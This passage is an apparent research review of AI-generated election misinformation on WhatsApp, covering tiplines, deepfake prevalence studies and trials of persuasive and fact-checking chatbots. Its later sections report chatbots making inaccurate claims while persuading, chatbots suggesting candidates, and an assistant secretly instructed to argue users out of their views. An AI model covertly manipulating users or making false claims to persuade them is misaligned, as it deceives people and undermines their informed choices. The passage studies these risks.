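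Submissions peaked on the two election days, when people had the least time to wait for an answer. Just over half of the users wrote only once, while 5% of users sent 41% of the different items, and one person sent 299. These frequent users are valuable because they report rumours that nobody else has. Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues suggest limiting the number of requests per user to protect tiplines from deliberate flooding, which AI has made easier. A strict limit would also shut out the most active users, and someone with many phone numbers could get around it.

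### India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit

Ordinary fact-checkers often lack the tools to tell whether AI made a recording. In March 2024, shortly before India's general election, the Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of Indian fact-checkers, set up a specialist tipline for deepfakes with Meta. According to MediaNews4U's *MCA and Meta partner to unveil WhatsApp Tipline to curb Deepfakes* (2024), anyone could send it audio notes and videos on WhatsApp.

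In *Year of elections*, Pamposh Raina describes how the unit she heads reaches a verdict on a recording. Staff first review it themselves. If they suspect AI, they run it through several detection tools. If at least three tools indicate AI, they send it to outside forensic experts. The unit then publishes a report and sends it to the person who asked.

Requiring three tools to agree prevents one faulty detector from causing a false alarm, but the rule misses more fakes when all the detectors are weak. Suppose the unit used five tools that made mistakes independently. If each tool caught 80% of fakes, at least three would agree on about 94% of them, but if each caught only 40%, that would fall to about 32%. These numbers are invented, but Raina says tools do have trouble with AI-generated speech, especially with music or noise in the background.

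This weakness matters because sound was a large part of the problem in 2024. During the election, the unit saw relatively few deepfakes and more videos of real footage with an AI-generated voice added. By that summer it had reviewed hundreds of different recordings. Raina wrote that the unit had detected AI "in varying degrees" but did not give the share of submissions that were AI-made. That share would be a poor guide to what people see on WhatsApp, because the unit asked specifically for recordings that people thought were AI-made.

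More recent figures from fact-checkers suggest that AI-made material has become more common. *BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026) found AI-generated content in 219 of BOOM's 1,067 fact-checks from 2025, or 20.5%, up from 8.35%. These fact-checks covered more than the messages sent to BOOM's tipline.

The unit's main task is to decide whether a recording is authentic, but an authentic recording can still contain a lie or carry a false caption. For these cases, the unit depends on 12 partner fact-checking organisations and includes their work in its replies. It offered users advice in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu on spotting AI-made media, and relied on its partners for translations from other languages.

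### Dubawa's chatbot in Nigeria

DUBAWA, a Nigerian fact-checking organisation, has tried to remove the wait. In May 2024 it launched a WhatsApp chatbot that uses a large language model to interpret questions and draws its answers from a limited set of trusted sources. If a news report contradicts a fact-check, the chatbot prioritises the fact-check. Its developers cut its response time from about 15 seconds to 5.

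Few people used the chatbot. By the organisation's own account, it had answered just over 1,100 requests from about 250 people, and staff listed low engagement as one of their main challenges. Each user asked about four questions on average, so people who tried it tended to come back. Brazil's electoral bot received about 200 times as many queries in eleven weeks, but WhatsApp promoted it, a government institution backed it, and there was an election.

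The developers also saw language as a major obstacle. They planned to add Arabic and French, which would help in other African countries but do little for Nigerians most comfortable in Yoruba or Igbo. DUBAWA publishes some fact-checks in Nigerian languages, so it may have reliable answers that the chatbot can't yet deliver to the people who need them.

### More readers, fewer staff

In November 2021, WhatsApp listed 54 fact-checking organisations with accounts on the app. More recent counts cover fact-checking as a whole. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide for Duke University's Reporters' Lab, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. More than 30 projects stopped publishing in 2025, and only 10 started.

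Money is the main difficulty. The International Fact-Checking Network surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries, and 76% described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. Grants provided 46.2% of the average organisation's income in 2025, and Meta's fact-checking programme provided 34.3%. Many tiplines therefore probably depend on the decisions of a few funders. That year, 38% of organisations cut full-time staff and 23% added some. About 62% had ten or fewer full-time employees.

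Still, 62% of the organisations reached more people than in 2024, though that doesn't necessarily mean more people got answers to their own questions. Over a quarter started or greatly expanded a WhatsApp channel, which sends the same posts to all its followers. A channel costs far less per person than a tipline and resembles the regular fact-checks that worked in South Africa, but it can't help someone who needs to know about a message that fact-checkers haven't seen.

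### People who never write in

In 2022, 14,959 people used the three Brazilian tiplines, about one in 10,000 of the country's internet users. To protect users' privacy, the fact-checkers replaced phone numbers with random codes and did not share age, gender, income or location. Hale and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether a tipline reached people in poor neighbourhoods or mainly well-educated people who already followed the news.

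On Checkpoint, 82% of the messages with checkable claims were in Hindi or English, while Tamil, Telugu and Marathi each accounted for about 2%. Proto had advertised the tipline most heavily in Hindi and English, so Tamil speakers may not have heard of it. They may also have doubted fewer messages, or doubted them and asked a relative instead. A household survey that asked people about their last doubtful message could distinguish between these explanations.

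Researchers also can't track an answer once it reaches the person who asked, so they don't know how often people pass it on to the group the rumour came from. Tipline operators could learn a little by putting a different link in each reply and counting how many people open it, but this would miss anyone who read only the summary to save data. Researchers could learn more by asking randomly chosen users to share the answer with the group, then surveying the other members a week later.

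## Message samples: how much AI-made content circulates

Tipline records contain only messages that somebody doubted. To estimate how much AI-made content people receive, researchers also need messages that nobody questioned, which they have to get from users or by joining groups.

### Donating messages and joining groups

One method is data donation. Nemani and Garimella, in *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, describe a collection from India's 2024 general election. A survey team picked 100 places in Uttar Pradesh, the country's most populous state, to reflect its mix of ages, religions and castes. There, 3,127 people donated more than 5.5 million messages from 4,818 groups. These included groups for families, workplaces, village councils and religious organisations, and only about 10% were explicitly political.

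Some people refuse to donate their messages, and those who run a party's propaganda groups have more reason to refuse than those who mostly receive family photos. The donation software also skips one-to-one chats and the smallest groups.

Researchers can also join groups, using public invitation links or an administrator's permission. They then see the whole conversation, including any corrections. But families don't post public invitations to their chats, so this method favours large groups that want new members, such as those that support a party. Shahi and Hale cite an estimate that up to 13% of images in large public groups during India's 2019 election were false or misleading, before AI image generators became widely available.

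To save labour and protect privacy, some researchers examine only messages that WhatsApp has labelled "forwarded many times", which made up about 1% of Nemani and Garimella's collection. The label depends on the length of the chain of forwards, so a party worker who posts a new picture directly in a thousand groups may reach a huge audience without triggering it.

### AI images in Uttar Pradesh

The early samples contained very little AI-made content. Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse* examined more than 2,000 viral items that about 400 people donated between August and October 2023, and found fewer than a dozen made with AI. Some were deceptive, such as pictures of a futuristic railway station that had supposedly opened in the city of Ayodhya. One video showed a muscular Hindu monk making hateful remarks about Muslims.

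Garimella and Simon Chauchard published a similar result in 2024. Tech Policy Press reports that their study covered 500 mobile internet users in Uttar Pradesh and 1,858 viral messages. About 1% of the messages, or fewer than two dozen, contained AI-made content. The two samples probably overlap, so the second may not independently confirm the first.

For their much larger study of the 2024 election, *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*, Chauchard and Garimella (2026) collected 2.1 million images from 3,547 people in Uttar Pradesh between March and July 2024. Nemani and Garimella seem to have used the same collection, although the counts differ somewhat.

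The researchers took a random tenth of the images. One AI model picked out those that might be AI-made, another checked its choices, and experts reviewed 3,158 flagged images. The experts confirmed that 0.7% of the sample was AI-made. The researchers then estimated how many AI images the first model had missed by testing it on pictures of known origin and checking some of the images it had discarded. Accounting for these misses raised the estimate to about 1.1%, with a margin of error from 0.9% to 1.8%.

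Chauchard and Garimella treat 1.1% as a lower bound. Their first model detected 98% of test images made with Stable Diffusion XL but only 49% of those made with FLUX.1, because the most photorealistic images were the hardest to detect. Someone faking a photograph of a riot would want a photorealistic image, so the images the researchers missed may be more deceptive than those they found.

Most of the AI images they found were harmless. About 67% were pictures that people send mainly to keep in touch, such as greetings and images of gods, and another 23% were art or entertainment. Only 3.7% were explicitly political. Since an estimated 1.1% of all images were AI-made, about one image in 2,500 was both AI-made and political. Misinformation was rare and consisted mostly of dubious health claims and idealised pictures of infrastructure. AI images were less likely than other images to be labelled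 "forwarded many times".

A small share of images can still reach nearly everyone. The participants supplied about 590 images each, so if 1.1% were AI-made, the average person would have received six or seven of them in five months. *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur* (Nanjappa, 2026) reports that 75% of voters were exposed to synthetic media during the 2024 election, but does not name the survey. That figure is compatible with the low share of AI-made images, most of which are likely to be greetings or pictures of gods. At a rate of 1.1%, someone who receives 125 images picked at random has about a 75% chance of seeing at least one that is AI-made.

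### Why people preferred cheapfakes

During the same election, hundreds of social media users shared a video in which India's home minister, Amit Shah, seemed to say that the ruling party wanted to abolish quotas for disadvantaged castes. According to BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*, someone had doctored old footage with basic editing tools. Cheapfakes like this were far more common than deepfakes. Tech Policy Press reports that only 2% of the stories reviewed by Project Shakti, a fact-checking effort backed by Google, involved deepfakes or other AI-made content.

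Chauchard and Garimella suggest several reasons. AI tools took effort to use, while cheapfakes cost less and were more persuasive. Many users were suspicious of the glossy look of AI images. Parties also already had networks to distribute whatever they made. In his earlier paper, Garimella argued that the BJP's WhatsApp operation mattered more than the ease of making content, because distributing a message and persuading people with it are harder than producing it.

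In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay put more weight on demand. They argue that people accept false stories that fit their views, so a miscaptioned photo is "good enough" and a more realistic fake adds little. They also point out that AI can improve a video but can't make its source more trustworthy. This second argument is weaker on WhatsApp, where a stranger's video can appear under the name of the relative who forwarded it.

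Fear of the consequences may also have discouraged people from making deceptive AI content. For *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), researchers interviewed 72 people in India and Taiwan in late 2023 and 2024. The Indian interviewees included political consultants, influencers, journalists and fact-checkers. Several creators said they avoided deceptive deepfakes because they feared arrest or losing future work. Indian fact-checkers noticed fewer voice clones made with ElevenLabs software after the company began charging a dollar a month. The researchers think the payment put people off because it linked them to an account in their own name.

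These explanations lead to different expectations about what will happen as AI tools improve. Chauchard and Garimella count effort and cost among the obstacles, and better tools reduce both. But Daepp and colleagues found little sign that technical barriers stopped people with skill or money. If fear of arrest matters most, known campaigners may continue to avoid deepfakes, but people who post anonymously or from abroad face much less risk of arrest. The creators also had a motive to describe their work as honest, so the interviews may understate how much deception went on.

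### Deepfakes in South African political groups

Deepfakes play a much larger part in *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa's 2024 Elections* (Gondwe, 2025). Research assistants collected 22,384 messages from 47 politically active groups between February and June 2024. Gondwe writes that WhatsApp groups "became saturated with highly convincing AI-generated content" before the vote.

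Three videos stood out. One showed US President Joe Biden threatening sanctions if the ruling African National Congress (ANC) won, another showed Donald Trump endorsing the new uMkhonto weSizwe (MK) party, and the third showed the rapper Eminem backing the Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF), a left-wing opposition party. Three people who belonged to several groups spread the Trump video from one group of more than 500 people to five others.

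Gondwe reports more than 158,000 views for the Trump video and more than 173,000 viewers for the Eminem one, but describes both figures as upper limits. They are based on the total membership of the groups where the videos appeared and, for the Trump video, on views on sites such as TikTok. If all 47 groups in the study had had 1,000 members, they would have held only 47,000 people, so most of the supposed viewers must have been outside the groups the researchers monitored.

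Some members posted fact-checks. Others dismissed them as propaganda, "mainstream manipulation" or foreign interference, or mocked them with emojis and memes, and the same videos later reappeared. In Garimella and colleagues' donated chats, by contrast, almost nobody offered a correction. Gondwe could not always tell whether a video or the fact-check came first, and did not measure what members believed, so the study would have missed people who accepted a fact-check without saying so.

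The South African results seem to contradict those from Uttar Pradesh, but the two studies measured different things:

| | Uttar Pradesh | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Source of messages | Donations from 3,547 people | 47 politically active groups |
| Material | Random tenth of 2.1 million images | 22,384 messages of various kinds |
| Method of checking | Two AI models, then human review | Fact-checking software and human coders |
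| Share made with AI | About 1.1% of images | Not reported |

The choice of groups alone could produce a large gap between estimates. Suppose every group shares the same number of images, a tenth of groups are political, and AI makes 20% of the images in political groups and none elsewhere. Researchers who joined only political groups would put AI's share of images at 20%, while researchers who sampled all groups would put it at 2%. In Uttar Pradesh, AI images were about twice as concentrated in religious, Hindu nationalist and BJP groups as in the whole sample.

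Gondwe's team also relied on MyFactChecker, an AI tool that compares messages with databases of verified information. Nobody had validated it for African languages, so bilingual coders checked and corrected its classifications. The team reported that 41% of the false or misleading messages appealed to fear, 32% appealed to identity and 27% imitated journalism. Any mistakes the coders missed would affect these percentages. Such tools work best on claims that fact-checkers have already examined, so MyFactChecker may identify a famous deepfake more easily than an obscure rumour in isiZulu.

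Gondwe shows that deepfakes circulated in political groups and that some members defended them. The study doesn't report what share of messages were AI-made, so it can't show whether deepfakes were more common than cheapfakes, even in those groups.

### Uses other than deception

Many political uses of AI involve no false claim for a relative to correct. Daepp and colleagues describe candidates who commissioned holiday greetings in their own cloned voices or used AI to dub their speeches into other languages. Creators also made flattering or mocking pictures that were obviously artificial. One consultant made an image deliberately "cartoony" and said that viewers who liked its message didn't care whether it was real. *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes* (Schneier on Security, 2024) reports that Modi shared an AI-made video of himself dancing.

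AI also helps campaigns say different things to different people. Daepp and colleagues found that creators in India used it to tailor videos to viewers' caste and occupation. A campaign could, for instance, show farmers a video about crop prices and shopkeepers one about taxes. Each version might be accurate, but few voters would see more than one, so they would have trouble noticing if the promises conflicted. Dhanuraj, Harilal and Solomon found 62 AI-related cases in 1,536 news articles from the first half of 2024. They also report that Indian parties sent voters personalised messages on WhatsApp.

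An influencer told Daepp and colleagues that ChatGPT was useful for varying the captions on posts. When many accounts post the same words, people notice that somebody is paying for the posts. Varied captions hide this and could also defeat claim matching. Consultants still hired people to post because labour was cheap.

Samples of viral messages are a poor way to find either practice. A video for one caste in one district may never travel far enough to earn the "forwarded many times" label. If a campaign writes a hundred versions of a caption, each one may look unimportant on its own. The interviews show that people in the business use these methods, but not how many messages they send.

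### Counts from 2025 and 2026

More recent figures come mainly from fact-checkers and show rapid growth. Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) reports on a study by Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking agency, that found a 308% increase, to about four times the 2024 level. AI-made content accounted for 25% of Lupa's fact-checks, according to Pesquisa FAPESP (2026), close to the 20.5% that BOOM reported in India for 2025.

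These percentages can't be compared with the 1.1% from Uttar Pradesh because fact-checkers choose what to investigate, and they skip ordinary messages such as good-morning greetings. Still, the share rose sharply at both organisations. They may have started looking harder for AI, but that probably doesn't explain all of the increase.

Before Brazil's 2026 election campaign, Lupa and FAAP, a university in São Paulo, found at least 40 viral AI-made political videos and images from February to June. OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026) reports that detection tools often failed to identify them. Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026) reports that Lupa's VigIA project had analysed 920 items made with AI by 2 October, shortly before the first round. Of these, 554 were deepfakes. Most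 of the 920 lacked the label that election rules require.

*Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports a total of 1,423 posts from 16 August to 24 October, the day before the run-off. Of these, 54% had no label. The total works out at about 20 new posts a day before the first round and 23 a day afterwards. The increase from 40 items before the campaign is less informative, because Lupa may have counted different kinds of posts.

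Verificado's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026) reports that false endorsements were the most common use of AI in the campaign and that some had millions of views. The videos of Trump and Eminem in South Africa were also false endorsements. Other posts showed ordinary people who don't exist. *How Pro-Bolsonaro Deep Fakes Have Fueled Disinformation Amid Brazil's Elections* (Panamerican Dispatch, 2026) describes an AI-made woman who dances beside the candidate Flávio Bolsonaro at a rally. Even if someone points out that she isn't real, the videos might still make his rallies look more fun.

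Lupa's totals don't show how much of this content reached private chats. A video in its count could have reached ten family groups or ten thousand. *Como o WhatsApp se tornou a linha central de transmissão* (Caniato, 2026) reports Lupa's finding that WhatsApp helps rumours from other networks go viral and makes them harder to trace. The totals also don't show what share of election posts were made with AI, because nobody counted the posts made without it.

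The Indian fact-checking site Alt News reviewed the AI fakes it had investigated in 2025. One showed the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi with a woman whom a social media user called the daughter of a drug lord. It was based on an older, genuine photograph of the two. Gandhi had aged in the new picture, but the woman had not, and she wore the same clothes and sunglasses. The fact-checkers confirmed their suspicion by generating a similar image from the old photograph. AI pictures can sometimes be traced to a source, but it took professionals to trace this one.

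Indian intelligence officials expect many more deepfakes before the 2027 state elections. One unnamed official told Nanjappa that hostile groups normally release five to ten deepfake videos of politicians a day, and could release at least 100 to 150 as the elections approach. Both figures are the official's estimates. None of the newer figures covers an African election.

### Text, audio and private conversations

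Researchers know least about AI-written text. Garimella found none in his 2023 sample, but noted that AI-written Hindi may still have been rare or that he may have been unable to recognise it. Text made up 44% of the messages that Nemani and Garimella analysed, so a study limited to images leaves out much of what people read. Even if software could reliably detect AI-written text, it would flag many innocent messages, such as a condolence note polished by a chatbot.

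AI-made audio is also easy to miss when it accompanies real footage, as in videos sent to India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit. Gondwe found fabricated recordings of the EFF's leader, Julius Malema, talking about reclaiming land from white South Africans. Most of these recordings built on real events, which could make them harder for a listener to reject.

Samples of group messages don't include conversations with chatbots. *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* (Panho, 2026) reports that researchers analysed 1,679 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other AI tools before Brazil's 2026 election, and found that the tools suggested candidates. *Boca de IA* (2026), from the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio, also found factual errors. Perplexity, an AI search tool, gave sources in 92% of its answers but invented information in 15%, the highest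 rate in the test. One of its answers said that Brazil would have no presidential election in 2026. Meta AI, WhatsApp's built-in assistant, did not identify 2026 as the current year.

Tests like these show what a chatbot may tell a voter, but not how many voters ask or whether they believe the answer. Researchers could ask people to donate their chatbot histories, as some already do with WhatsApp messages, but those with the most personal conversations would probably be the least willing to share them.

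## Trials of AI that persuades and AI that checks

Most of what researchers know about private conversations with chatbots comes from trials. In a typical persuasion trial, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI instructed to change their minds. Other participants have a neutral chat or none. The AI's effect is the difference, in points, between the two groups' final ratings.

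### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 language models tried to persuade tens of thousands of UK adults on 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges but stayed for about seven, which took about nine minutes. The conversations shifted their views by an average of 9.4 points.

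GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, changed people's views 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) asked 835 US adults to read short texts on ten political issues. Texts by GPT-4, an older model, changed views no more than a neutral text did. A small open model did better after the researchers trained it on persuasive arguments.

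The UK experiments also suggest that training matters more than size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing power to build a model would add 1.6 points to its effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also used a second model to choose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 options. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Some open models can run on a laptop, so a campaign with little money could use one without the safeguards that companies build into their chatbots.

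Campaigns in India tailor messages to voters' caste and occupation, but in the UK experiments, giving the AI personal details about the user added only 0.4 points. Telling it to use facts and evidence helped much more, raising the effect to 10.6 points from 8.3 when it was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

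Many of those claims were wrong. The researchers rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. They estimate that combining the most persuasive settings would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. With those settings, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate.

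The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but didn't change more minds. A chatbot with plenty of accurate information might therefore persuade people about as well as one that makes things up, which is encouraging for people who want to use AI to correct rumours.

### Choosing a candidate

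People's views of candidates are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in Nature by Vargiu and Nai (2025), describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the candidate rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The AI had more influence on people who had opposed the candidate, and it was more persuasive when it talked about policy instead of personality.

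A similar experiment in Massachusetts, about a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, found an effect of more than ten points. Voters had probably thought less about psychedelics than about Trump. The researchers also ran experiments before national elections in Canada and Poland. Across countries and models, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told them all to stick to facts.

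Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. Comparing this figure with the chatbot results overstates the chatbots' advantage, because an advert has to compete for attention, while trial participants had agreed to talk. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. This could have made them more resistant than someone who doesn't know what the chatbot is for.

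### AI against human persuaders

Early research suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, mostly in the US, and found almost no overall difference between AI and people (0.02 SD). But results varied widely between studies, and several used GPT-3, which was already years old. More than half of the 12 comparisons involved a single message instead of a conversation.

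Newer models have out-persuaded human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in text conversations with strangers in the UK. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising company, and half had held at least 10,000 or so conversations in their careers.

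| Human persuader | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's main advantage was speed. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

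Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation could therefore matter a good deal the night before an election but little if it took place long before.

AI can also change what people do. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21. *AI out-persuades expert humans* also cites an earlier series of UK trials, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), in which AI got people to sign real petitions. In those trials, conversations full of information were less effective at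 getting people to act, so the best way to change people's opinions may not be the best way to get them to vote.

None of the human persuaders in these trials knew the people they were writing to. A daughter can't type 37 claims in 15 minutes, but her father may trust her because he has known her all her life. The trials didn't test whether that trust would make up for the AI's speed.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

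Participants in most of these trials were paid to discuss politics with a chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied people using one for their own purposes. The researchers built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers secretly told the assistant to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did so only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

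Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved people by 0.034 standard deviations (SD). A separate group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end of the trial, which moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. On a question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation would shift a vote by an estimated 21 percentage points. The estimate for the hidden arguments is one point, a shift that could be due to chance.

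The assistant had few chances to bring up basic income, and after five weeks only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade had heard it do so. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, but 40% still never heard the assistant mention basic income. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Participants still rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

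These results are reassuring about a company that secretly changes the instructions of an assistant people already use. They are less informative about a campaign that starts the conversation itself. If an open conversation shifts support by 21 points, a campaign could move the total by one point by holding such conversations with only about 5% of voters. People seldom start these conversations themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections and voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with its assistant, Claude, in late September 2026.

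### Applying the results to India, Brazil and Africa

The persuasion trials described so far took place mainly in the UK and the US, with others in Canada and Poland. Trials in Hindi, Portuguese, Swahili or Hausa seem very rare. Eke and colleagues (2026) registered a trial in Benin in April 2026 and wrote in *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information* that there was almost no causal evidence on the political effects of chatbots, and none from a low-income country.

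Some of the findings probably apply in other countries. There is no obvious reason why a conversation would persuade people more than a fixed text in Britain but not in India, or why people in one country would remember an argument for much longer than people in another. The size of the effects is harder to predict.

AI persuasion could have larger effects where people have less information. In the UK experiments with debaters and canvassers, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. A villager who hears about a new law only from a chatbot has little to compare its claims with. But everyone in those experiments could read long messages in English, so the pattern may not hold for people with little schooling.

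The effects could also be smaller. A 300-word reply is hard work for someone who reads slowly on a small screen, and models may write less convincingly in languages with little training text. Speech would help people who can't read well. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) describes a trial in which 616 people talked aloud with GPT-4o about a contested issue. Their opinions shifted even when the AI had no instructions to take a side. But saying 300 words takes about two minutes, so a speaking AI loses some of the advantage that made it more persuasive than the debaters.

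Newer models have since surpassed all those used in these trials. In the UK experiments, larger models were somewhat more persuasive, and newer training sometimes added to the effect. Velez and colleagues cite *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) for the finding that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tend to be more persuasive than models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The published figures may therefore understate how persuasive a current model can be in a 15-minute conversation with a willing person, although better models don't make people more willing to start one.

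### A conversation nobody else sees

An uncle's relatives can object to a video he forwards, but they don't see his private conversation with a chatbot. They may find out about it only when he mentions his new opinion at dinner, perhaps weeks later.

By then she has no message to check. He may remember the conclusion but few of the claims that led to it, which would leave her little to look up. Even if he shows her the conversation, it could contain 37 claims, which would take her more than an hour to check at two minutes each. A tipline can't easily help either, because the chatbot wrote its replies for one person, so they are unlikely to match an existing fact-check.

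The uncle is also unlikely to ask for help, because people have no particular reason to show a relative a conversation they enjoyed and found informative. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people felt they had learned just as much from them.

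In principle, software on his phone could warn him that a chatbot was trying to persuade him. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could recognise persuasive writing. The models recognised blatant AI-written persuasion more easily than persuasion written by people, but their scores fell by about 20% when an AI had rewritten a text to be subtle. The study covered six European languages, including English and French, but no Indian or indigenous African ones.

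One drawback of private conversation for the persuader is that a chatbot has to win over each person separately, while a forwarded video can reach thousands without further effort. An uncle who has been persuaded may also repeat the chatbot's claims in the family group, where his niece can finally answer him.

### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

The same kind of conversation can reduce false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which talking to an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 SD. That is larger than most effects in the trials of lessons and regular fact-checks, though those interventions aimed to improve people's judgement of many claims.

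A chatbot that aimed to teach people how to check claims themselves did much worse. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested it in India, the US and Singapore in late 2024 and early 2025, with about 2,200 people in the main analysis. Participants saw genuine photographs with false captions, a common kind of cheapfake. The chatbot asked some of them about the picture, the caption, the source and the evidence before giving its verdict. Others got a written explanation or only links to sources, and a comparison group got no fact-check.

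Immediately afterwards, people who had a guided conversation with the chatbot were 0.10 SD better at telling true claims from false ones. Giving people a written explanation or a few links had no detectable effect on this. All three approaches made people less willing to share false claims, by about the same amount (0.11 to 0.12 SD).

A week later, the chatbot's advantage had gone. In India, the performance of people who had used it seemed to have declined relative to that of people who got no help, even on claims they had never discussed with it. The evidence for a decline is weak, because the result for all three countries together could be due to chance. But there was no sign that people had learned to check claims without the chatbot. Jaidka and colleagues suggest that they trusted its verdicts without practising its method.

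The researchers also cite a trial in the US and India in which people who got political information from a chatbot felt more knowledgeable than those who read the same information as a list, but were worse at recognising misinformation. By contrast, written fact-checks they cite from Nigeria, South Africa and two other countries still had an effect after two weeks. A chatbot may help people check a particular message without making them better at judging later ones.

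Chatbots can also inform people without winning them over to a party. In two US survey experiments reported in Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning*, people who used ChatGPT to look up crime rates or vaccine safety learned about as much as people who used Google. In *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), a chatbot that took its answers from official party documents taught young adults what the parties stood for without changing how they felt about the parties.

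### WhatsApp trials in Benin and Brazil

The Benin trial should provide some of the missing evidence from Africa. Eke and colleagues planned to recruit about 3,000 students in person at two public universities before the presidential election of 12 April 2026, and to divide them at random into three groups of 1,000:

- One group got no chatbot.
- One group got encouragement to use a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp.
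- One group got encouragement to use the same chatbot and AskVera, a fact-checking chatbot.

The researchers covered the cost of using the chatbots, which matters in a country where they put internet access at 32%. They also offered rewards for doing well in quizzes to encourage chatbot use between 2 April and mid-May. They planned to measure what students knew about current events, whether and how they voted, what they thought of candidates and how much they trusted institutions. The trial registry lists the project as ongoing, with an end date of June 2027.

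The researchers can compare the second and third groups to find out what a fact-checking chatbot adds for someone who already has a general one. They can't find out what it does alone, because no group gets only AskVera. The records of how students used the chatbots may be as useful as the survey answers. If students with free access to AskVera seldom send it anything, better answers alone won't make it an effective defence. The trial also tests AskVera under favourable conditions, since most people in Benin have less schooling than university students and many have no internet access.

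The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes the plan for the Brazilian trial, which would test whether short AI conversations on WhatsApp reduce belief in conspiracy theories and increase trust in the democratic process. The conversations would be held around the October 2026 elections with people who distrust electoral institutions. The AI would use methods such as motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change.

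An increase in trust is harder to interpret than an increase in knowledge, because trust can rise when people drop a false belief, such as that voting machines are rigged, or when they stop worrying about a real problem at their polling station. A separate measure of factual beliefs would help the researchers tell these apart.

### How often chatbots get it wrong

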